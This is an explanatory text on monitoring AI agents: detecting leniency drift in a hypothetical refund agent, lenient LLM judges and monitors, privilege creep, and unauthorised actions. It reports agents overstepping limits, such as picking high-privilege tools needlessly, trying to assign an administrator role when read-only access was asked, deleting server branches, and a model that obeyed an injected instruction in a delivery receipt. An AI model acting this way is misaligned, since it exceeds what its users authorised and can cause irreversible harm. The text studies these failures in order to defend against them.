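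An alarm on the approval rate is easy to run and can show that the decisions, the cases or both have changed. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that decisions have become more lenient, and they can become more lenient while the approval rate stays steady. Comparing approval rates within each recorded category, such as electronics or clothing, removes some of the ambiguity. It doesn't help if the change is in something the shop doesn't record, such as how many customers lie.

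### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct test is to have people decide some cases again. The shop draws a random sample of approvals, removes the agent's decision and reasoning, and gives a trained reviewer the records as they stood when the agent decided. The reviewer must not see the agent's decision because people who see a decision tend to go along with it, as the Durham officers often did with their risk tool.

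In the example, 2.6% of approvals are wrongful at first and 4.9% after the agent becomes lenient. If more valid requests caused the higher approval rate, the wrongful share would fall to 1.8%. Reviewing approvals therefore distinguishes leniency from a change in the cases. However, the shop needs to review roughly 1,070 approvals from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Samples of 200 would contain about 5 wrongful approvals before the change and 10 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

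Refusals are needed to distinguish leniency from poorer discrimination, because about 5% of approvals are wrongful in both cases. A lenient agent turns away few valid requests, so the wrongful share of its refusals halves from 18% to 9%, whereas with poorer discrimination it would rise to 33%. Detecting the halving takes only about 220 refusals from each period. The shop still needs to sample approvals too, because a fall in wrongful refusals could also mean that the agent has improved. By weighting the two samples by the actual numbers of approvals and refusals, the shop can estimate *H*, *F*, *d'* and *c*.

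Reviewers can become more lenient too. If the shop compares the reviews from January with those from June, it can't tell a change in the agent from a change in the reviewers. It should instead mix January's cases into June's sample, remove the dates from the files, and have the same reviewers decide both sets.

### Comparing deciders who receive random cases

Random assignment makes it possible to compare decision-makers without re-deciding their cases, because it gives them similar cases on average. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to study bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They had records of 758,027 defendants. Which judge hears a case depends mainly on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse, on the same weekday and in the same month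 see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. Since their caseloads were alike, the difference must come from the judges. "Lenient" here means only that a judge has a high release rate, which may be lawful.

Kleinberg and colleagues then asked whether the judges only set different thresholds or also ranked defendants badly. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. If judges differed only in their thresholds, the stricter ones should have jailed the riskiest of the defendants released by the most lenient judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all its additional detentions among the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those detentions came from that group. The researchers concluded that the judges were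 misjudging risk, not simply setting a high bar for detention.

The researchers found no support for the objection that the most lenient judges may be unusually good at noticing things the records leave out. If they were, the people they released should be safer than similar-looking people released by other judges. But a model trained only on the most lenient judges' releases predicted outcomes for the stricter judges' releases about equally well.

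The shop can keep a frozen copy of the agent from January and randomly assign each new request to either that copy or the current agent, with equal probability. After ten days, each has decided about 2,500 requests. If the frozen copy approves 78% and the current agent 82.4%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2.2 to 6.6 points, and a change in customers can't explain the difference. But an improvement in the agent might explain part of it. An agent that accepted 99% of valid requests and still only 10% of invalid ones would have an approval rate of 81.2%. Reviewers therefore need to examine a sample of decisions from both groups.

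This comparison also fails if the frozen copy depends on something that can still change. When both versions read the same policy file or call the same outside vendor's model, a change to that file or model loosens both equally, and the difference between them stays at zero.

### Comparing near-identical cases

A monitor can also invent cases to compare with each real one. In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues describe such a monitor for a hypothetical university that scores doctoral applicants on the rank of their last university, their grade average and a test result. After each score, the monitor searches for invented applicants who are very similar to the real one but receive a very different score. It can't try every possible applicant, so it uses earlier results to guide the search toward likely failures.

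A "fairness contract" defines what is similar and what is different. It consists of a distance between inputs, *d*<sub>In</sub>, a distance between outputs, *d*<sub>Out</sub>, and a function *f* that states how far apart two outputs may be. For a real applicant *i* and any other input *i′*, the system *P* must satisfy

*d*<sub>Out</sub>(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i′*)) ≤ *f*(*d*<sub>In</sub>(*i*, *i′*)).

For the refund agent, the shop could define the input distance to ignore everything the policy doesn't mention. Two requests that differ only in the customer's tone then have a distance of zero, so the agent must decide them the same way. If it refuses a plainly worded request but approves the same request with a sad story attached, the monitor has found a cause of leniency that approval rates would not reveal. A change in the mix of customers can't explain the difference, because both versions concern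 the same order.

Some differences are justified, though, and software can't reliably decide which ones. For example, requests made on day 30 and day 31 are nearly identical, but the policy requires opposite decisions. Baum and colleagues therefore have the monitor alert a person, who judges whether the difference is justified.

The method misses an agent that has loosened its standard evenly, because that agent still treats like cases alike. To catch this, the shop has to compare the agent's decisions over time, for example by running the same 200 borderline requests through it every month with payments disabled. If the agent approved 40 of them in January and 70 in June, its standard has loosened, regardless of any change in the real requests. The shop has to remove any test request that a new policy would decide differently, so that the correct answers stay the same.

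### Outcomes that only accepted cases reveal

A reviewer can re-decide a refund from the evidence in the file, but for many other decisions the file doesn't show whether the decision was right. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples: a lender sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains, earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed, so the observed cases are not a random sample.

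The missing outcomes can leave the acceptance standard almost completely unknown. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants, and 4 of the 80 default. If all 20 refused applicants would have defaulted, there were 24 bad risks and the lender accepted 17% of them. If all 20 would have repaid, there were 4 bad risks and the lender accepted all of them. *F* could lie anywhere between 17% and 100%, so the lender can't calculate *d'* or *c*.

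Randomly assigning some cases to a very lenient decider narrows the range of possible error rates. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* describes a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants, so that almost every outcome can be observed. The lender could send a small random share of applicants to a process that approves 98% of them. If 8% of these borrowers default, between 7.8% and 9.8% of all applicants are bad risks, and the lender's normal process accepts between 41% and 51% of them, apart from sampling error. The lender would have to make some loans that it expects to lose. The harm would be greater in bail, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants just to measure its judges.

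*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a simpler method called contraction, which doesn't require guessing the outcomes of refused cases. It starts with the cases accepted by the most lenient decider, whose outcomes are known. The rule under test then refuses more of these cases until its acceptance rate equals that of a stricter decider, and the analyst compares the two failure rates. Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to compare their model with judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number in order of the model's predicted risk would have reduced failures by 20.1%. Contraction can only add refusals, so it can't evaluate a rule that accepts people whom every decider refused.

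Another option is to give each refused case the outcome of similar accepted cases, but this can be badly misleading when deciders use information missing from the records. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who see gang tattoos that the records don't mention and jail every young defendant who has one. The released young defendants all lack tattoos, so using their outcomes for the jailed ones would make the jailed ones look too safe. The same bias would make a lenient decider look better than it is, because the cases it wrongly accepts would seem harmless.

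Recent work has not solved the problem of selective labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between deciders to recover missing information, but finds that exact answers require overly strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers when deciders know things that the data do not contain, unless it assumes, among other things, that observed and unobserved cases with the same recorded features have similar outcomes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) still describes selective labels as the core problem in evaluating such systems.

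Leniency at least produces some evidence, because the extra loans a lenient lender approves will eventually be repaid or not. The evidence arrives late, perhaps after a year of bad loans, and a recession could cause the same rise in defaults.

### Decisions that change the outcome

Even the observed outcomes can mislead when a decision changes them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to the hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors schedule an early follow-up appointment for high-risk patients, which may prevent the return. If 40 of 100 high-risk patients would return without a follow-up, and the appointments prevent half of these returns, the hospital sees only 20. The algorithm then looks half as accurate as it is because the doctors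 acted on its predictions.

A fraud check can have the same effect on refunds. If the agent asks for a photo whenever a request looks suspicious, some dishonest customers will give up, and the remaining suspicious requests will be mostly valid. A manager who takes this as proof that the agent is too suspicious may drop the photo requirement, and the fraud will come back.

Feng and colleagues compare six monitoring procedures that take this into account, combining three measures with two sources of data. A monitor can track the average accuracy of the predictions, their accuracy within known groups of patients, or whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The data can come from normal practice or from a trial that assigns follow-ups at random with known probabilities. In the trial, patients whose assignment was less likely count for more. For example, a patient who had a 25%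 chance of going without a follow-up, and did go without one, counts as four patients when the monitor estimates what happens without follow-ups.

In simulations with a sudden fall in performance, a naive monitor that ignored the effect of the follow-ups was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other settings. Of the procedures that corrected for the follow-ups, those that looked for overly extreme predictions consistently detected the change best. Randomization helped only when the change affected patients with a follow-up, who were less common in normal practice, and it slowed detection when the change affected patients without one. These are simulations of one hospital problem, but they are a good reason not to assume that a randomized trial always makes the better monitor. Without randomization, however, the hospital has to assume that it knows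 everything that influenced the doctors' choices, which it can't verify from the data.

### How lenient are language models as judges?

Many developers use a language model as a judge to grade or approve another system's output. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often such judges accept good work and how often they reject bad work. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models to establish the right answers. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this tendency agreeableness bias.

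Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time, while one that accepts everything without reading it is right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, the highest rate, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, the lowest rate. Its *d'* and *c* suggest that it was stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. Its *d'* is 1.07 and its *c* is −0.45, compared with 1.08 and −1.21 for a judge that accepts exactly 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. Low sensitivity is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to fix a lenient judge by telling it to be strict, because a stricter threshold alone mainly replaces wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

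Combining the judges helped a little. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the fourteen judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But all fourteen judges missed the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it. The study covers one task, and the models are now old.

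Newer judges can be far more accurate, but their leniency still varies. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of models, prompts and rating scales. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. On "near-agreement" items, the leniency rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. One possible explanation in the study is that Gemini favored its own family, since the answers under review came from another Google model. Asking the judges to reason for longer changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

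Judges of computer-use agents, which operate software on a person's behalf, also tend to be lenient. *OSReward* (2026) measured separately how many successes and how many failures each judge recognized. A large group accepted nearly everything, while a smaller group that included GPT-5.2 caught more failures but also rejected more successes. Accepting an incomplete task as complete was the most common error for every judge and made up two thirds of all errors. This is a particular problem for using language models to detect shortcuts, because skipping a step is one way to leave a task incomplete.

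Judges may also be more lenient when told about the consequences of their verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judges that their verdict would have consequences for the model under review, such as retraining or shutdown. The study reports systematic leniency, and in 58 of 72 comparisons the judges found the same amount of unsafe content as before or less. The 58 include comparisons with no change, so that count alone overstates the evidence for leniency. Leaving the consequences out of a judge's instructions still seems wise and has no downside.

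A judge that approves everything would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is good. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that nearly always repeated their own verdicts but were strongly biased by the order in which they saw the answers. Net scores can also mislead, because opposite errors cancel out. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency as the judge's average total minus the correct total, on tests where each answer has to contain certain elements. By that measure, a judge that wrongly credits five elements and wrongly denies five others has a leniency of zero. The paper's glossary also defines false-accept and false-reject rates, and both are useful when choosing a judge.

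### When a lenient judge decides or monitors

Suppose the shop used a judge that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid requests as its refund agent. These rates come from feedback on student programs, so they are only an illustration. The agent would approve 459 of 500 requests a day, 75 of them wrongly. An alarm that compares the agent's decisions with its past ones would not go off, because the agent would have been this lenient from the start. The shop would have to compare the agent's decisions with human ones before giving it access to the payment system.

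Now suppose the shop keeps its original agent and uses the same judge to monitor the agent's approvals. Because the judge accepts 75% of invalid requests and rejects 4% of valid ones, the monitor has a 75% miss rate and a 4% false alarm rate. At first, the agent makes 10 wrongful approvals a day, and the monitor flags about 18 approvals, most of them valid. When the agent becomes lenient and its wrongful approvals double to 20, the monitor flags about 21, and the flagged share of approvals rises only from 4.5% to 5.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such rates with human-labeled cases, but a corrected average doesn't identify which refunds were wrong.

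The monitor may do even worse if it runs on the same model as the agent. The invalid requests that reach it are the ones the agent has already accepted, and a second copy of the model is likely to accept many of them too. A different model is a better choice, but all fourteen of Jain and colleagues' judges missed some of the same invalid feedback, which suggests that different models make some of the same mistakes. People still need to review a sample by hand to catch these.

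Giving the judge a new model or a longer prompt can change the number of flags even if the refund agent decides exactly as it did before. The shop should run the old and new judges on the same few hundred cases before it switches, and then start a new baseline.

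## Privilege creep

An agent that completes every check and applies a steady standard can still become more dangerous, because its permissions may keep growing. The usual benchmark for those permissions is the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in, since an attacker who takes over the refund agent can't misuse a permission the agent doesn't have.

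Companies usually apply the principle of least privilege to roles rather than tasks. A clerk who handles refunds, complaints and address changes gets the permissions for all three at once, because nobody has time to change them whenever the clerk switches tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents don't need this compromise. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so the software that assigns them could work out which permissions each one needs.

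### Four kinds of authority

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, distinguish four sets of permissions at each step of a task:

- *Required authority* is the smallest set of permissions that the step needs.
- *Granted authority* is what someone has explicitly allowed the agent to do.
- *Reachable authority* is everything the agent could do at that moment.
- *Exercised authority* is what the agent actually does.

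A settings page usually lists granted authority, and a trace records exercised authority. Required authority has to come from the written procedure.

Reachable authority is the hardest to establish because it can exceed what anyone granted. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count as reachable everything an agent can cause the system to do, including through tools that have their own credentials. For example, the shop may give the refund agent a tool for looking up customers. If the tool logs in to the customer database with an administrator's password and passes on any command it receives, the agent can delete customer records, although nobody gave it that permission. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds two indirect routes. An agent without access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access or influence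 another agent that already has access.

### Three problems that resemble privilege creep

Over-provisioning means that the agent has too much authority from its first day. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that summarizes the open issues in one GitHub repository, a shared folder for a software project. The assistant needs only two read-only tools, but an older type of access token with full repository rights gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can open. The remedy is to issue a narrower token at the start. To tell over-provisioning from privilege creep, a reviewer has to compare the settings at two times several months apart.

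Privilege creep can consist entirely of small increases in authority that somebody approved, each for a good reason at the time. It differs from privilege escalation, which is a single jump in authority, such as when an agent submits a job from an account with more rights than its own.

Function creep is a change in what the system is for. An essay from the AI Now Institute quotes the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, who defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a data-processing system's proper activity. The Dutch study *Function creep and privacy* also includes linking a system or its data to others with a different purpose. It would be function creep if the shop started using its refund records to decide which customers may buy on credit, even if the agent needed no new permission. Raising the payment limit adds authority but not a new kind of decision.

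Privilege creep and function creep often occur together, because a new function may need new permissions that remain after the function ends. The AI Now essay describes function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems operate. That claim may be too broad, but it is a good reason to review an agent's permissions whenever its job changes.

### Measuring authority that outlives its use

Yu and colleagues propose measures that count unneeded permissions at every step. If *A<sub>t</sub>* is the set of permissions reachable just before step *t*, and *P<sub>t</sub>* is the set that the step requires, then over a task of *T* steps

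capability-step exposure = Σ |*A<sub>t</sub>* \ *P<sub>t</sub>*|, for *t* = 1 to *T*.

The evaluator counts the reachable permissions that each step does not need and adds up the counts across steps. *Stale-after-use exposure* includes only permissions that the task needed earlier and will not need again. *Residual privilege debt* is the number of permissions still reachable after the task ends.

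Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one permission. The table compares three ways to grant the permissions.

| | Unneeded at step 1 | Unneeded at step 2 | Unneeded at step 3 | Capability-step exposure | Stale-after-use exposure | Residual privilege debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant everything at the start** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
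| **Grant on demand, never revoke** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Expire each permission after its step** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the total exposure but leaves stale-after-use exposure at 3, because the agent keeps the reading permission through steps 2 and 3 and the permission to change settings through step 3, after it has stopped needing them. Yu and colleagues therefore treat stale-after-use exposure as the direct measure of privilege creep. A company that introduced on-demand grants could truthfully report a 50% fall in total exposure without having reduced privilege creep.

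### The replay and the model test

Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 invented workflows for storage, communication and cloud services under four policies. The replay used fixed sequences of requests and no language model. These are the averages when the requests contained no attack:

| | Capability-step exposure | Stale-after-use exposure | Residual privilege debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full access** | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
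| **Grant everything the task needs at the start** | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| **Grant on demand, never revoke** | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| **Expire each permission after its step** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full access has the highest total because it includes many permissions the task never needs, which account for 91.33 of the 117.33. Its stale-after-use exposure is no higher than that of the other two policies that never revoke permissions.

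The design of the workflows determines these results. Every step needs exactly one permission and no workflow needs the same permission twice, so a workflow with *T* steps scores *T*(*T* − 1) if the agent gets every permission at the start and half that if it gets them on demand. The replay confirms that the measures work as intended, but it can't show how common privilege creep is. Long tasks deserve attention because doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the exposure.

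The zeros in the last row are the best possible score because they assume an oracle that specifies in advance which permission each step needs. A real system would have to work this out. If it grants too little access, the agent can't finish the task, and if it grants too much, some exposure returns. The zeros therefore don't predict how well short-lived permissions would work in practice.

The model test covers one workflow, in which Qwen2 7B, a small and now old language model, had to read an email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, the model then received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. It tried to do so in all 12. The message went out in the nine runs where the permission to send was still active, but not in the three where it had expired. The model completed its original task every time.

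The three repetitions under each policy produced identical decisions, so they provide little more evidence than a single run. The protection also depends on timing. If the malicious instruction had arrived before the approved reply, the permission to send would still have been active, and expiry alone could not have stopped a message to the wrong address.

When permissions accumulate over months, stale-after-use exposure depends on where the shop sets the start and end of a task. Suppose the refund agent gains one permission a month for special projects and keeps them all. After a year, every refund starts with 12 permissions it does not need. If the shop measures each refund separately, the measure counts none of the 12, because no step of that refund needed them, and they look the same as over-provisioning. To recognize them as privilege creep, the shop has to treat the whole year as one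 workflow or record why it granted each permission.

### Permissions that nobody revokes

A system's authority grows most simply when people add permissions and don't remove them. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes this in coding agents, whose users keep a file of what the agent may do. Users grant permissions under a deadline and rarely revoke them. They have more incentive to add permissions than to remove them, because a missing permission stops work the same day, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

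Agents that remember earlier sessions make privilege creep worse. If permissions reset after every task, a forgotten permission disappears, but a persistent agent can carry it into the next task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Researchers have built mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them during use or make them expire with age.

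### Agents that choose stronger tools

Agents may also use more authority than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete it. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model could use the normal personnel form or overwrite the company database. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

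Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks when they had not yet tried every low-privilege one. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10% of tasks, mostly after failures. It chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

General safety training did not reliably reduce unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. It lowered one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from doing a legitimate task with low-privilege tools. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and reduced unnecessary use by Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

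Models may choose high-privilege tools because they fail to identify which tools are more powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati et al., October 2026) tested this by adding a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and running the same 544 tasks on eight models. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most. It used a high-privilege tool too early in 38.4% of tasks without the labels and 19.1% with them. Labels that gave response times instead did not reduce the rate for any model, so the privilege information mattered, not just the extra text.

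However, the labels often only delayed the use of a high-privilege tool. Qwen3.5-397B tried all the low-privilege tools first, got an error from each, and then used a high-privilege one. The share of tasks in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, although every low-privilege tool would have worked on a second try. When the researchers also told the model to prefer low privilege and to retry, it completed 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

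Both studies used simulated tools, and the setup can matter as much as the model. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the June study and 12.9% in the October study, partly because it often called nonexistent tools after an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a high-privilege tool, but without labels or special instructions it completed only 19.9% of tasks in the October study. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then reported the failure, which a shop might well prefer.

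Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model in a more realistic environment, a sandbox where its commands had real effects. Successful runs that exceeded the task's authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of all runs. The lower figure comes from the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, that attempt reached 97.6% safe success, while the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu also recorded the authority the model tried to use when the system blocked it. An operator should do the same, because a log of only successful actions would omit these attempts.

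Choosing a stronger tool doesn't by itself expand what an agent can do, because the agent already has the tool. But it can lead to privilege creep, because regular use makes an unnecessary permission look necessary, and a reviewer may then keep it. An agent can also cause privilege creep directly by granting lasting permissions. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked Anthropic's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it.

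### People who widen the rules

People also widen an agent's permissions to avoid interruptions. Claude Code can ask for approval before it runs a command in the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Users can avoid these requests by writing an allow-rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow-rule by June, and that the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks.

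Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule. Nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one if the percentages are of all users, and about half do if they are only of users with a rule.

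The share can't keep growing by 5 points every 5 weeks, because it would reach 100% in about a year. It also counts users with at least one rule, not how much each user's agent can do, so it is indirect evidence of privilege creep. Anthropic published the figures to support a new default, auto mode, in which software judges commands so the user doesn't have to. The company therefore has a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual permissions, although the figures come from actual settings, not opinions.

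Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again if the user switches to another mode. An audit in auto mode that lists only the active rules would therefore omit authority the agent could regain.

### How common is it?

Vendor surveys give high figures but are weak evidence. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 65% of 202 surveyed IT and security leaders said an AI agent at their company had acted outside its intended scope. Enterprise Management Associates conducted the survey for Cequence Security, which sells security products and benefits from alarming results. The respondents also judged for themselves what "outside its intended scope" meant, so their answers could include ordinary errors and function creep as well as excess authority.

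The figure also counts companies, so a company with one incident among 10,000 agents counts the same as a company whose only agent causes one every day. Companies that keep poor records may not know of their incidents, which would make the figure too low. The survey's report attributes the incidents to a widening gap between what agents are permitted to do and what they need to do, but surveying each company once can't establish that cause.

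In the survey, 48.5% of respondents were very confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access when setting them up. At least 15.8% of respondents were therefore very confident without having taken that step.

Measuring permissions directly avoids relying on self-reports. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis in which identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. These figures suggest that excess privileges are very common, but they don't show how many were there from the start.

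### Comparing permissions held with permissions used

The simplest detector lists every permission and the date the agent last used it. Suppose the shop does this on 1 October and flags every permission that the agent has not used for 90 days:

| Permission | Last used | Needed for the agent's work? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read order records | Today | Yes | No |
| Pay refunds within the normal limit | Today | Yes | No |
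| Pay refunds above the normal limit | December | No, the holiday season is over | Yes |
| Edit customer addresses | March | No, the project has ended | Yes |
| Administer the order database | Yesterday | No, reading is enough | No |
| Correct last year's tax records | January | Yes, once a year | Yes |

The detector misses one of the three unnecessary permissions, a miss rate of 33%. If the shop counts the tax permission as acceptable, the detector also wrongly flags one of the three acceptable permissions, a false alarm rate of 33%. Six permissions are too few to estimate the detector's error rates in general.

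The missed permission, administrator rights, is the most dangerous one. It looks necessary because the agent uses it to read orders. The shop also has to check whether a weaker permission could have done the same work. ToolPrivBench suggests looking first at days when the normal tools were failing.

### Expiry dates

A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so nobody has to notice that it is unnecessary. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories.

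Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that more powerful permissions expire sooner. In their example, the agent can keep read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. They also charge the agent's budget for the extra authority it holds, to give it a reason to return permissions early. The proposal is a design with a short simulation, and they leave open whether agents would respond to the charges.

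Automatic renewal defeats the purpose of an expiry date. A monitor should therefore count how often the shop renews permissions that the agent hasn't used. It should also check that expired credentials have stopped working, since some services store a token and accept it for a while after its owner revokes it. The shop can test this by trying an expired credential on a harmless request.

### Inventories of delegated credentials

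Neither usage records nor expiry dates help with credentials that the shop doesn't know about. An inventory of reachable authority can find them as follows:

1. List the agent's own permissions and credentials, and the tools and other agents it can call.
2. For each tool or agent on the list, add the credentials it uses.
3. Add any access that the agent can approve, for itself or for others.
4. Repeat for every newly listed tool or agent until nothing new appears.

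In the earlier example, this would reveal the administrator's password inside the customer lookup tool. The result may overstate what the agent can do, because a well-designed tool accepts only a few commands, however much access its password grants. The shop can check this by trying forbidden commands on a test copy of the database. Even a careful inventory may be incomplete, because Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa regard reliably identifying everything an agent can reach as an unsolved research problem.

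### Alerts on changes to the settings

An alert on every change to the permission settings can detect added privileges before the agent uses them. When someone raises the agent's payment limit for the holidays, the monitor can prompt that person to enter a reason and an end date while they still remember both. Judging whether the agent may use the higher limit for a particular payment is a separate task.

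Authority can also grow without a change to the settings. A token that covers all of a user's repositories gains access to another whenever the user joins a new one. The shop therefore also needs to repeat the inventory regularly and compare it with an approved starting list. If it compares each month only with the month before, a system that gains one extra permission a month will never show a large change. Limits on running totals also address this problem.

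### The permission used once a year

Every January, the refund agent needs a special permission for one day to correct the previous year's tax records. A detector that flags permissions unused for 90 days would flag this one for about 275 days a year. If a reviewer who doesn't know about the January job removes the permission, the job will fail.

A 400-day window would avoid this false alarm but delay the discovery of obsolete permissions. If the agent last edited a customer address on 1 March, a 90-day window would flag that permission on 30 May, and a 400-day window only on 5 April of the following year. No window solves the problem, because for most of the year neither an annual permission nor an abandoned one is used, so their usage records look the same. The inventory therefore has to include the reason for each permission, its owner and the date the agent will next need it.

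It is debatable whether the annual permission counts as privilege creep. It meets the definition used here on 364 days of the year, when it exceeds what the current task needs. But it is not stale by CreepScope's measure if the workflow lasts several years, because the agent will need it again. Yu and colleagues' test workflows don't settle the question, since none of them needs the same permission twice.

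The shop can avoid the question by granting the permission for one day each January. An attacker could then use it for one day a year instead of 365. Granting the permission should then trigger an alert every January, and the same alert in June would be a reason to investigate.

The risk is that nobody issues the permission in time. The agent's official route would then be blocked, which is the condition under which Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw the most shortcuts. If the agent still had administrator rights to a database with the tax records, it might use those rights instead. The shop should schedule the grant in advance, test it before the day, and make sure the agent can report a missing permission.

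A product recall may require thousands of refunds at a few hours' notice, so the shop can't schedule the permission on a calendar. It can instead prepare the permission in advance and let a named manager activate it for one day. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of rule a "prescript". It must be followed before access is allowed, and it gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

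## Checking whether an action was authorised

An agent can hold exactly the permissions its task needs and still do something nobody agreed to. A permission lets it take a certain kind of action, but the person in charge may not have consented to this particular action, on this target and with these effects.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes two such cases from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies can exist on the user's computer and on the team's shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them. It had permission to do so, but the user may have meant only the local copies.

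In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly asked for a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel, and that job could have belonged to a colleague.

Narrower permissions would not fully solve this problem, because an agent with permission to delete an abandoned branch on the server can also delete one that a colleague is using. Similarly, if a manager tells the refund agent to "clear the old requests", it could refuse 300 customers at once using only its normal permission to refuse refunds, when the manager probably wanted it to decide the requests. A gate therefore has to compare each action with what the user asked for.

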